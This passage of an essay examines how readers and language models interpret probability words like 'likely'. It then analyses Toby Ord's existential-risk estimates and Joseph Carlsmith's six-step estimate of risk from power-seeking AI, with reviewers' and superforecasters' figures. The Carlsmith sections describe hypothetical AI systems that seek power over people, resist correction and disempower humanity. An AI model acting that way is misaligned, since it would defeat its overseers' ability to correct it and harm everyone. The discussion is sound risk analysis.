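How people read "likely" also depends on the event it describes. Participants in Illinois gave "likely" significantly higher values in a sentence about extreme hot nights and cold days than in one about a four-meter rise in sea level. Budescu and colleagues suspected that vagueness was responsible, because "most extreme" nights and days are much less clearly defined than a rise in meters, but they note that the events also differed in other ways, including severity. "Catastrophe" is both vague and severe, so it matters which of these properties changes the reading and in which direction.

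The best-known influence on how readers interpret such phrases is the base rate, or how often events of that kind happen. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986), in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, found that people give the same phrase a higher number when they think the event is common. A forecast that snow is "likely" suggests a higher probability in January than in October. One can picture the reader as taking a weighted average of the word's usual meaning and her prior belief about the event. If "likely" usually means 70% to her and she gives that meaning four fifths of the weight, she will read it as 68% for an event with a base rate of 60%, and as about 56% for an event that almost never happens.

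If this account is right, readers will probably take "an existential catastrophe is likely" to mean less than the usual 70%, because humanity has never gone extinct. How much less depends on the comparison they make. Someone who thinks of extinct species or collapsed civilizations starts from a higher base rate than someone who thinks only of humanity's survival so far.

The effect of severity is harder to study, because the worst outcomes also tend to be rare. *Contextual effects in the interpretations of probability words* (Weber and Hilton, 1990) used medical examples and found that how people interpreted a probability word depended on how serious a condition was as well as on how common they thought it was. Harris and Corner (2011) compared severe and neutral outcomes in descriptions of environmental risks, and found that participants gave the same phrase higher probabilities when the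 outcome was severe.

Psychologists have proposed several explanations, which imply different readings of Ana's sentence. One is that people err on the high side when underestimating a danger would be worse than overestimating it. Underestimating a flood can get people killed, whereas overestimating it may only waste some sandbags. If this explanation is right, "catastrophe is likely" should sound like more than 70%, at least to readers who think something can be done about it. Readers who believe humanity is helpless would have no reason to err in either direction.

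Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) offered a different explanation, based on politeness. A doctor who tells a patient he will "possibly" go deaf may be breaking bad news gently, and a patient who suspects this will assume the real probability is higher. If so, the effect should depend on the speaker. A researcher who has spent years warning the public about extinction doesn't seem to be sparing anyone's feelings, so readers have no reason to adjust her "likely" upwards.

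Readers may even adjust the probability downwards when the outcome is severe. Patt and Schrag (2003) found that speakers and listeners interpret probability words differently, and that the interpretations vary with severity. They worried that the public would therefore underestimate the probabilities in the panel's reports. This would happen if speakers normally use stronger words for graver outcomes and listeners have learned to allow for it. A listener who hears that extinction is "likely" will then assume some exaggeration, and will underestimate the probability if the speaker was using a fixed scale, on which "likely" means the same for extinction as for rain.

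These explanations can all be true of different people, or of one person listening to different speakers. An experiment could separate them by giving participants the same sentence about extinction and changing only the speaker, from a campaigner to a reluctant official to an insurance company's statistician. The politeness account predicts that participants will infer a higher probability from the official than from the campaigner, and the cost-of-errors account predicts no difference. The experiments so far have dealt with illnesses and environmental hazards, which are very different from the permanent loss of humanity's future. We therefore don't yet know the direction of the effect for "catastrophe is likely".

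Base rates and severity change the number that a listener takes from "likely." Rival outcomes seem to affect that number less than they affect the speaker's choice of the word, since they hardly changed the numerical estimates in Windschitl and Wells's raffle.

### Why speakers choose words anyway

Experts still use these words despite the problems. People tend to state probabilities in words but want numbers from others, a tendency Erev and Cohen (1990) called the "preference paradox."

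Intelligence analysts use words instead of numbers to avoid false precision and to make their errors harder to expose, and people in other fields have much the same reasons. Ho and colleagues give the example of courts, which explain "reasonable doubt" with other vague phrases such as "firmly convinced" rather than figures such as 90%, partly because a figure would impose greater accountability. Committees have a further reason to use words. The panel's authors may disagree about a probability but can still all sign a sentence that says "likely", much as Sherman Kent's colleagues did with "serious possibility" in 1951.

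Readers have to guess what probability a phrase like "likely" stands for. Both they and the writers tend to overlook this guess, because people assume that others understand the phrases as they do. Budescu and colleagues suspect that readers often disagree more about what a phrase means than the panel's authors disagreed about the probability. When that happens, the phrase adds more uncertainty than it was meant to express.

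People therefore tend to want numbers from others but prefer to use words themselves. Ana may write "unlikely" in her own paper and complain when a colleague does the same. Anyone collecting researchers' credences has to ask for a number explicitly, because most researchers won't volunteer one. Printing a range beside the word suits both sides fairly well. It lets the speaker keep a natural phrase without committing to a single figure, and the listener no longer has to guess what the phrase means.

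### Language models as readers

Many people now get summaries of reports from language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. A model may have to interpret a report's "likely" and then choose its own word for the summary.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 language models what probability, on a scale from 0 to 100, each of 11 expressions conveys. The models ranged from small open ones, such as Llama 3 8B, to GPT-5.5, and each answered ten times per expression. The paper compared their answers with a 1990 review by Mosteller and Youtz, which combined 20 studies of human readers.

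The models' estimates were mostly close to people's. The expressions came out in the same order, and the estimates for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" nearly matched. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and about 37 for people. People also disagree most about this word, since some take it to mean close to zero and others close to 50.

The models gave higher numbers than people to most expressions. The difference shows up in the sum of the values for a word and its opposite. If "likely" means 70%, "unlikely" should mean 30%, and the two should sum to 100. People's values sum to only 85, and the models' to about 96. For "probable" and "improbable", the sums are 84 and about 91. The models are more consistent than people here, but they also attach slightly different numbers to the words than their users do. A patient who reads in a model's answer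 that side effects are "unlikely" will probably think of a lower number than the model would give for the word. Petridis and colleagues found some sign that the gap is about two points larger for negative words, but they regard this as only suggestive.

They also tested each model's self-consistency by giving it a number, asking for a word that described it, and then asking in a separate query what number that word stood for. If a model turns 83 into "very likely" and "very likely" into 90, the error is seven points. A model that ignored the word and always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6, but four of the smaller models did worse than 25. For one of these, Mistral 7B, the researchers could not distinguish the results from chance.

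These words were presented without a claim attached, and adding a claim makes the interpretation worse. Petridis and colleagues report a finding by Belem and colleagues (2024), who had models interpret other people's statements of uncertainty. The models gave the same expression a higher probability when they judged the statement true than when they judged it false. A listener should take "likely" to express the speaker's belief, regardless of the listener's own. People also make this mistake, but the effect was substantially larger in the models.

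If someone uses a model to read a hundred essays on extinction and estimate each writer's credence from phrases such as "likely" and "a real danger", the model's own estimate of extinction risk could bias all hundred results in the same direction, and averaging them would not remove the error. One could test for this by giving the model the same phrases attached to claims for which it has no estimate of its own.

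### Language models as writers

A language model that understands "likely" may still use it badly. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) compares what small open models wrote with how sure they were, measured by asking the same question repeatedly and checking how often the answers agreed. A model that names the same film director nine times out of ten should sound confident, and one that names him three times out of ten should say the answer is doubtful. The paper scores the match from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that the wording is unrelated to the model's confidence.

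With ordinary instructions, three models scored 0.52 or 0.53. Asking them to express their uncertainty raised the scores only to between 0.55 and 0.59, so the models added cautious phrases but mostly in the wrong places. Eikema and colleagues then trained the models on examples in which the phrase matched the model's actual consistency. They took the meaning of each phrase from human readings, in which "likely" stood for 55% to 70%. The best version of this training raised the scores to between 0.71 and 0.79.

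A phrase can match a model's confidence and still mislead if the model is often confidently wrong. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore compared a model's words with whether its answers were correct. They first compiled the probabilities people assign to 115 expressions, averaging 336 ratings each. "Likely" was 65.5% and "very likely" about 85%, close to the medians in Illinois. Then they had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answer science questions in its own words, and calculated which probabilities for its expressions would best predict whether it was right.

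The two sets of values were very different. "Almost certain" was 92% for people and 68% for GPT-4o, and "very likely" was 85% for people and 36% for GPT-4o. "I think" was 63% for people and 71% for GPT-4o, so on these questions GPT-4o's "I think" was a better sign of a correct answer than its "almost certain".

The calculation put "likely" at zero, which would mean that every answer GPT-4o marked that way was wrong. That is hard to believe, and the other values may be unreliable too. They also don't measure how GPT-4o would interpret "likely" in somebody else's sentence. But the problem extends beyond one set of science questions. Duan and colleagues used the human values to rank GPT-4o's answers to a set of school mathematics problems from most to least trustworthy, and the ranking was worse than chance.

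## Toby Ord's one in six

Writers can avoid the ambiguity of "likely" by giving a number. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord did so in his book *The Precipice* (2020), putting the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six.

Ord explained why he gives numbers in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a 2020 podcast interview. He thought it would be almost irresponsible to write a whole book about existential risks and describe them only in words like "serious" or "severe". A driver who puts on a seat belt is taking a tiny risk seriously, so a reader can't tell from the word "serious" whether Ord means one in a million or one in ten.

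### The table

Ord gives a separate estimate for each source of catastrophe.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Chance in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1 billion |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1 million |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
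| Other human-caused risks, such as dystopias and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
| AI with goals that conflict with humanity's ("unaligned AI") | 1 in 10 |
| **All sources** | **1 in 6** |

The rows add up to 19%, but this sum double-counts cases in which two of these catastrophes would have struck in the same century. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one is 17.8%, close to one in six. AI accounts for more than half of the total, and natural risks account for almost none of it.

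The estimates in the table rest on very different evidence. Humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries of natural hazards, so Ord reasons that the natural risk per century must be less than one in 2,000. No such record exists for AI. Ord reached his 10% by combining a 50% chance that someone creates something more intelligent than humanity this century with a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future.

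Ord's interviewer, Robert Wiblin, introduced the table as a list of chances of human extinction, but Ord also includes an irrevocable collapse of civilization. For slow dangers such as climate change, he counts a catastrophe if humanity passes the point of no return within the hundred years, even if the worst effects come later.

### How Ord wants the numbers read

Ord told 80,000 Hours that he had tried to keep these "subjective estimates" separate from the book's scientific figures, such as the chance that an asteroid more than ten kilometers across hits the Earth. He didn't expect a couple of pages about a danger to compel readers to accept his number, but he thought they would want to know what he believed, and he called one in six his "best guess". The number is therefore most naturally read as an all-things-considered credence rather than an independent impression.

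In the table's caption, Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. This fits the way he rounds, because rounding to the nearest power of ten can alone put an estimate off by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. For AI, a factor of three either way gives a range of about 3% to 30%.

Other people disagree with Ord by far more than that. In a public database of existential risk estimates compiled by Michael Aird (2020), James Fodor's figure for unaligned AI is 0.05%, 200 times lower than Ord's, although Fodor adds that nobody should take his numbers very seriously. In the online discussion of *The Precipice Revisited*, a later talk by Ord, one critic puts the risk of extinction from nuclear war about 9,000 times below the value the critic attributes to Ord. Another participant replied that a model fitted to so few data points could be badly wrong.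 That possibility matters a lot for tiny probabilities. If the critic's model has a 1% chance of being wrong, and Ord's value is right in that case, the overall estimate is about 90 times what the model gives, though still about 100 times lower than Ord's.

Ord's figures also allow for the efforts he expects humanity to make, so they are estimates of the chance that catastrophe actually happens, not the chance that it would happen if people did nothing more to prevent it. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, assume that, unless the estimator states otherwise, estimates of this kind describe "business as usual", in which people stay about as committed to reducing a risk as they are now. A reader who takes one in six that way will think Ord sees less danger than he does. Two people who agree about the danger can also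 give different totals because one has more faith in governments to reduce it.

### Directions instead of new numbers

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord gave no new risk estimates. He said that he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that "none of them have moved that far." He did say that climate risk was down, nuclear risk was up, and the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed.

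The estimated climate risk fell for two reasons. Emissions were heading for the lower half of the range scientists had considered, and the climate panel had narrowed its "likely" range for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Ord points out that lower emissions make the world safer, while the narrower range means we learned it had been safer all along. A credence can fall for either reason, so a lower number doesn't by itself show that anyone's efforts worked.

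On nuclear risk, Ord cited the invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia, and a collapse in funding for arms-control work. Even if these had doubled the risk, to one in 500, his total would have risen by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The total would change much only if he revised his estimates for AI or engineered pandemics.

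In the podcast episode *Toby Ord* (2025), Ord called the case for existential risk from AI "certainly less speculative now" than when he wrote the book, though he added that some bright people in the field still think it overblown. He described four dangers: a takeover by AI systems, a takeover by people who control such systems, weapons that terrorists build with an AI's advice, and a gradual loss of human power. It isn't clear how many of these he meant his one in ten for "unaligned AI" to cover.

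In July 2026, Ord told Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI was 2038. He meant systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that at least double the speed of scientific progress. If he gives even odds by 2038, his credence for the whole century must be well above the 50% he used in 2020. Raising that factor to 90% and leaving the other at 20% would give an AI risk of 18%. But the 18% cannot be attributed to Ord, because the 50% was for anything more intelligent than humanity, which is a different event, and he may have changed his mind about the 20%.

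### Similar figures for different things

Ord's total is similar to several others in Aird's database, including the median answer at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes and estimates by the philosophers John Leslie and Will MacAskill, the astronomer Martin Rees, and Fergus Simpson.

| Estimate | Figure | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | about 17% | existential catastrophe | to 2120 |
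| 2008 conference | 19% | human extinction | to 2100 |
| Simpson, 2016 | 0.2% a year | "global catastrophic risk" | coming century |
| Leslie, 1996 | 30% or more | human extinction | next five centuries |
| Rees, 2003 | 50% or more | end of present civilization | to 2100 |
| MacAskill, 2019–20 | 1% | existential catastrophe | 21st century |

Leslie's 30% covers five centuries. Spread evenly, it comes to about 7% per century, less than half of Ord's 17%. The conference's 19% is only two points above Ord's figure, but it was for extinction alone and over a slightly shorter period, so the people at the conference were more pessimistic than that gap suggests. Rees was writing about the end of our present civilization, and humanity might survive that and rebuild.

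Simpson's 0.2% a year comes to 18% over a century, within two points of Ord's estimate, but his method is completely different. He revives the Doomsday argument, which estimates how long humanity will last from our position among all the people who will ever live, and he does not study pandemics, weapons or AI. For anyone who rejects the Doomsday argument, the near agreement is therefore no reason to put more trust in Ord's estimate.

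The same thing happens in the AI row. Aird lists both Ord and the AI researcher Paul Christiano at about 10%. Ord's figure is the probability of an event by 2120, while Christiano's is the share of the future's expected value that humanity loses because it may fail to align AI, with no date. Christiano also said he had made the number up and would give different ones if asked again.

Agreement between estimates would be stronger evidence if the estimators had worked independently. Aird warns that many of them had probably seen one another's figures or talked at length. The 2008 conference took place at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord later worked on his book.

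Whether such differences matter depends on what the number is for. Rowe and Beard distinguish between predicting a catastrophe, deciding which dangers to work on first, and getting different groups to cooperate. A ranking is enough for deciding what to work on first, and parts of Ord's ranking would survive large errors in his estimates. He rates AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war. Even if he has overestimated AI by a factor of three and underestimated nuclear war by the same factor, AI is still 11 times as dangerous. But AI and engineered pandemics are only a factor of three apart, so an error of that size in either estimate could make them equal.

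Some published figures are assumptions rather than estimates. An economist may assume a yearly chance of extinction only to decide how much to discount benefits in the distant future. Aird left out the figure from the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, because its purpose was not to estimate the risk.

A range can avoid false precision, but policymakers may misread a wide one. Rowe and Beard cite an estimate that the yearly probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is between 0.001% and 7%, or between 0.1% and 99.9% over a century. They expect some policymakers to ignore the danger because so little seems known about it, and others to focus on the middle of the range. They think the high upper end is itself a reason to pay attention.

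### Is one in six "likely"?

One in six is about 17%, so if "likely" means more probable than not, Ord does not think catastrophe is likely. An American intelligence analyst would have to call an event with that probability "very unlikely", and a British one would have to call it "highly unlikely".

If "likely" means more probable than the alternative, Ord's one in six does not make catastrophe likely, because survival is five times as probable. If it means more probable than one expected, catastrophe could be likely to someone who had considered only natural hazards. Ord's figure is more than 1,600 times the risk from those hazards, which is around one in 10,000 per century.

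If "likely" means probable enough to act on, one in six is alarming. It is the chance of dying in one round of Russian roulette, which nobody would agree to play on the grounds that death was "very unlikely". People reasonably take precautions against much smaller risks. They wear helmets to cycle, for example, though a 35-mile ride carries only about a one-in-a-million chance of death.

### When a precaution pays for itself

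A helmet is cheap, though, and many measures against existential risk are not. Suppose that a precaution costs C and reduces the probability of catastrophe, p, by a fraction f of its present value. Let L be the number of lives that a catastrophe would cost, including future lives that would never begin, and let v be the price of saving one life in some other way. The precaution saves more lives than the alternative if p × f × L is greater than C/v. The break-even credence is therefore

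p* = C / (v × f × L).

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, discusses a model in which governments spend $250 billion to reduce biological risk by 1% of its value. Suppose that the same sum bought the same reduction in existential risk from all sources. Thorstad, a philosopher who is skeptical of longtermism, also cites an estimate from the charity evaluator GiveWell that bed nets against malaria save a life for about $5,000. At that price, $250 billion would save 50 million people, so the precaution has to do better than that. (In practice, the cheap opportunities would run out long before then, which would make the precaution look better.)

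| What a catastrophe would cost | Lives | Break-even credence |
|---|---|---|
| Ten billion people living this century | 10 billion | 50% |
| Those people and their successors, with a one-in-six risk in every later century | 60 billion | about 8% |
| A billion people on Earth at any time for a billion years | 10 million billion | 1 in 2 million |

At Ord's one in six, the precaution saves an expected 17 million lives or so in the first row, a third as many as the bed nets. In the second row, where humanity can expect five more centuries if it survives this one, the precaution saves an expected 100 million lives, twice as many as the bed nets. The third row uses Nick Bostrom's figure for an Earth-bound future, which he considers conservative. With stakes that large, the precaution is worth buying even for someone who thinks catastrophe is extremely improbable.

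A cheaper precaution can be worth its cost even without astronomical stakes. Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill suggest that it is plausible to assign a probability of at least one in 100,000 to $1 billion of well-targeted spending averting an AI catastrophe. At one in 100,000, the spending would save 100,000 of the ten billion people in the first row in expectation, at $10,000 each. With the future in the second row, the cost falls to about $1,700 per life, well below the cost of saving a life with bed nets. Whether a one in six chance of catastrophe is "likely enough" to justify a precaution therefore depends on the precaution as well as on the catastrophe.

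The low break-even credence in the third row assumes that a precaution protects a long future. Thorstad calculates that the risk per century must be below about two in a million for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years. Ord's figure for this century is about 90,000 times higher. If the risk stays near that figure, the future that a precaution protects will probably be short.

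Believing the risk is high can weaken the case for reducing it. With a constant risk r per century, humanity can expect to last about 1/r centuries, and lowering the risk by a small amount d adds about d/r² centuries. If r is 20 times higher, the same reduction adds about 1/400 as many centuries. In one version of the biosecurity model, saving a year of life costs $18 to $50. Thorstad finds about the same cost when the total risk is 1% per century, but $7,100 to $20,000 when it is 20%. If the spending reduces the risk only in this century, the cost at 20% rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health programs cost about $100 per year of life saved.

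### The argument over "non-negligible"

Longtermists can consistently believe in both high existential risk and an enormous future if the danger is temporary. Under the "time of perils" hypothesis, the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad considers this implausible and poorly supported. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell answers that the hypothesis needs only "non-negligible" credence, because even a 1% chance that it is true makes the stakes high in expectation if they are extremely high when it is true.

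Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects to using the word "non-negligible" in place of evidence. The hypothesis combines several strong claims: risk is 10–20% this century, falls by a factor of 10,000 or 100,000 within a few centuries, and then stays low without exception for perhaps a billion years. He doesn't think it is obvious that this combination deserves a probability of 1%, one in 100,000, or even one in a million billion.

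He also points out that anyone can invent a hypothesis with huge stakes. His example is a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future must listen to endless Christmas carols. We dismiss this as absurd and give it next to no probability, rather than inventing an equally large benefit to cancel it out. A longtermist who wants to give the time of perils a higher probability has to argue for it.

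In the comments, Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had been explaining how expected value works, using 1% as an illustration, and wasn't addressing people who think the true figure is negligible. He objected that Thorstad's earlier paper called the hypothesis "inconclusive" and "probably false" as if that were enough to dismiss it. He also denied that the time of carols is remotely as credible as the time of perils. Another commenter thought the real dispute was about the number, and would probably side with Chappell against anyone who put it below about one in 10,000.

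The figures in the table show that Chappell is right about the logic. If the risk stays at one in six, 60 billion lives are at stake. Adding a 1% chance of Bostrom's billion-year future raises the expected stakes to about 100 trillion lives and lowers the break-even credence for the $250 billion precaution from 8% to one in 20,000. A very long future would add fewer than 60 billion expected lives only if its probability were below about one in 170,000, which is far lower than "probably false" implies.

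But a few strong claims can together have a probability that low. If someone gives each of Thorstad's four claims a 5% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the hypothesis has a probability of one in 160,000. Somebody who accepts Ord's figure for this century has already granted the first claim, so they would have to give the other three an average of about 2% each to reach the same probability. Those percentages are low, but not absurd for a claim about the next billion years.

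Thorstad adds that longtermists can't repeat the move indefinitely. They use it for the time of perils, for the size of the future population, and again for disputed principles about how to act under uncertainty. Three 1% chances multiply to one in a million, which reduces Bostrom's ten million billion lives to ten billion. This argument is weaker against the largest estimates. Some longtermists start from 10⁵² future lives, and a dozen 1% chances would still leave 10²⁸.

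Chappell's comparison between the perils and the carols is much harder to make with numbers like that. People can reasonably assign 1% to one hypothesis and almost nothing to the other, but nobody has the evidence to tell a probability of 10⁻²⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁵, or to show that good futures that improbable outweigh the equally improbable terrible ones. Thorstad's demand for direct arguments is strongest for such tiny probabilities. It applies less to Ord's one in six, which can justify some precautions for the sake of people alive today, but a reader still needs arguments for the 10% that Ord assigns to AI.

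## Joseph Carlsmith's six-step estimate

Ord reached his 10% for AI by multiplying two probabilities. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, split a similar worry into six claims and gave each a probability. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) set a deadline of 2070 for the claims, to remind readers that they or their children could expect to live to see the outcome.

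Carlsmith was worried about AI systems with three properties, which he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having power over people. Power helps with almost any goal, so an APS system may have a reason to seek it whatever its goal is. If its goal conflicts with what people want, it also has a reason to resist correction. Carlsmith contrasts this with contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

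### The six claims

Each percentage in the middle column is conditional on all the claims above it.

| Claim about the period to 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| **Timing:** building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| **Incentives:** people have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| **Alignment:** systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
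| **Damage:** some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| **Disempowerment:** this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| **Catastrophe:** that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit all six claims. The estimate leaves out other dangers from AI, such as people using it to seize power.

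Carlsmith gave the premise that alignment is hard only 40% because a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and he thought ordinary testing would catch many problems unless the system hid them. He did expect it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any situation. He also gave disempowerment only 40%, because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of the loss of all human control. Governments and companies might still recover at that point, though he thought things would be "looking dire".

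Carlsmith asked readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. He didn't think he had defined the claims precisely enough for a prediction market, and his overall figure moved between about 1% and 10% with his mood. He preferred numbers to a phrase like "significant risk" because he could use them to communicate his best guess and make it easier for others to disagree productively. He also doubted detailed stories about the future in general, and he knew that most of his friends and colleagues already worried about AI. He tried to allow for both, so the 5% is closer to an all-things-considered credence than to an independent impression.

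### How much the inputs matter

Halving any one of the six probabilities halves the result. A change of ten percentage points therefore changes the result more when the probability is low. Cutting the alignment figure from 40% to 30% removes a quarter of the total risk, while cutting the catastrophe figure from 95% to 85% removes about a tenth.

The next table keeps four of Carlsmith's six figures and varies the other two, alignment and disempowerment, using answers that other people gave to the same questions.

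| | Disempowerment 5% | Disempowerment 40% | Disempowerment 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alignment 15%** | 0.2% | 1.9% | 4.6% |
| **Alignment 40%** | 0.6% | 5.1% | 12.2% |
| **Alignment 75%** | 1.2% | 9.6% | 22.9% |

The highest result is about 95 times the lowest. Even lowering all six of Carlsmith's figures by just ten percentage points gives 1.6%, and raising them by ten points (or to 100%, for the last one) gives 12.7%. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave results from about 1% to about 40%.

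### What the reviewers answered

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review the report and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith (2021) collected twelve of these reviews in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, adding some later. Ten of the reviewers gave figures that fit into one table. The reviewers supplied the overall probabilities themselves and did not always get them by multiplying the probabilities of the steps.

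| Reviewer | Timing | Incentives | Alignment | Damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| *Carlsmith* | *65%* | *80%* | *40%* | *65%* | *40%* | *95%* | *5%* |
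| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

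An anonymous computer scientist put the total below 0.001%, but may have misread the last claim. At the other extreme, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, put it above 77%, almost four million times Thorstad's figure.

Alignment and disempowerment account for most of the spread. Lifland's total is about 74 times Garfinkel's. His figure is 5 times as high for alignment, 2.7 times for disempowerment and 2.2 times for timing, and the other three claims together contribute a factor of only 2.6. Thorstad's and Carlsmith's totals differ by a factor of about 230,000, and alignment and disempowerment alone account for a factor of 32,000.

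The reviewers disagreed about how hard it would be to train a capable system that doesn't seek power. Garfinkel thought developers might easily select for systems that behave well, and doubted that capable systems would tend to seek power. Wallace suspected that nobody could build capable systems without understanding their goals fairly well. Soares expected civilization to respond so incompetently that humanity could fail even if the technical problem was not especially hard.

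The dispute about disempowerment was largely over "warning shots", smaller disasters that frighten people into acting. Aschenbrenner thought correction would be relatively easy because many actors would have powerful AI and could defend themselves with it. Soares thought that only a narrow range of abilities would let a system do a trillion dollars of damage without also letting it defeat humanity. If he is right, the first big disaster will probably leave people unable to correct the problem.

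People can give similar totals for very different reasons. Wallace and the anonymous engineer both said 2%, but Wallace doubted that anyone would build APS systems by 2070 and the engineer doubted that they would do much damage. Good news about the safety of existing systems should reassure the engineer more than Wallace.

The reviewers had also seen Carlsmith's numbers, which may have pulled theirs towards his. Four gave exactly his 80% for incentives, and Aschenbrenner repeated three of his six figures. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, who writes for the Alignment Newsletter, filled in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, then decided he had set the damage figure too low and raised the total to about 4%. His result is good evidence against simple copying, but it is weaker evidence that 5% is right because he had read the same arguments in the same order.

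### What the superforecasters answered

Open Philanthropy also paid for a second round of answers, from superforecasters recruited by the forecasting company Good Judgment. They first worked alone, then questioned each other's views as a team, and made their final forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* gives their median answers.

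| | Timing | Incentives | Alignment | Damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |

The superforecasters gave the early claims higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and mostly disagreed with him about how well humanity would cope. Their medians imply a 42% chance that people will have strong reasons to build APS systems and will find them hard to align, twice his 21%. If that happens, their medians imply about a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, compared with his 25%.

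They also gave only a 40% probability that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith said he was less inclined to defer to them on this because it is largely a question of ethics. That seems reasonable, because the answer depends on how one values the futures that remain, as Greaves's definitions show. A good record of predicting elections doesn't help much with that judgment. But replacing their 40% with his 95% only raises the product of their medians from 0.2% to 0.5%.

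Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only a little. The superforecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how much to trust their judgement on questions that resolve decades later. He had also taken into account beforehand that many thoughtful people see less risk than he does.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares and his MIRI colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky think the method itself makes the answer too low. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* sets out Yudkowsky's objection with an example. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential nominee. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance of surviving each, and so about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had survived four stages. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of surviving the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump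 75%.

A 2% forecast can be reasonable even if the event happens. Silver's more telling mistake was giving Trump only even odds at each of the next two stages if he survived the first four. Surviving those four would have shown that Trump was a much stronger candidate than Silver had assumed.

Later steps may not be properly conditioned on earlier ones. Suppose Ana thinks the world's institutions are equally likely to be competent or incompetent. In a competent world, each of four dangerous steps has a 20% chance of happening, and in an incompetent one each has an 80% chance. Averaged over both worlds, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying four of these gives about 6%. The right answer is about 21%, because each step that happens is evidence that the institutions are incompetent, which makes the next step more probable. Multiplying conditional probabilities is still valid, but Ana has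 to imagine each earlier disaster vividly enough to change her mind about the world, which is hard when it hasn't happened.

Reluctance to give high probabilities can make the final estimate far too low. If the right probability for each of six steps is 95%, the product is 74%, but a cautious person who says 80% each time gets 26%. No single answer looks unreasonable, but with enough steps the same caution can make almost anything look improbable.

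A catastrophe can happen without all six steps. Carlsmith's examples include a laboratory that builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, and a system that people deploy by accident. As he says in the report, his figure is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070.

Rob Bensinger made a related complaint in the online discussion of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He argued that a 5% chance of disaster by 2070 means 95% confidence that there won't be one, which seemed to him "an awful lot of confidence". So a skeptic who gives every alarming claim a low probability in order to be modest is making a very confident claim about survival.

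### Carlsmith's replies

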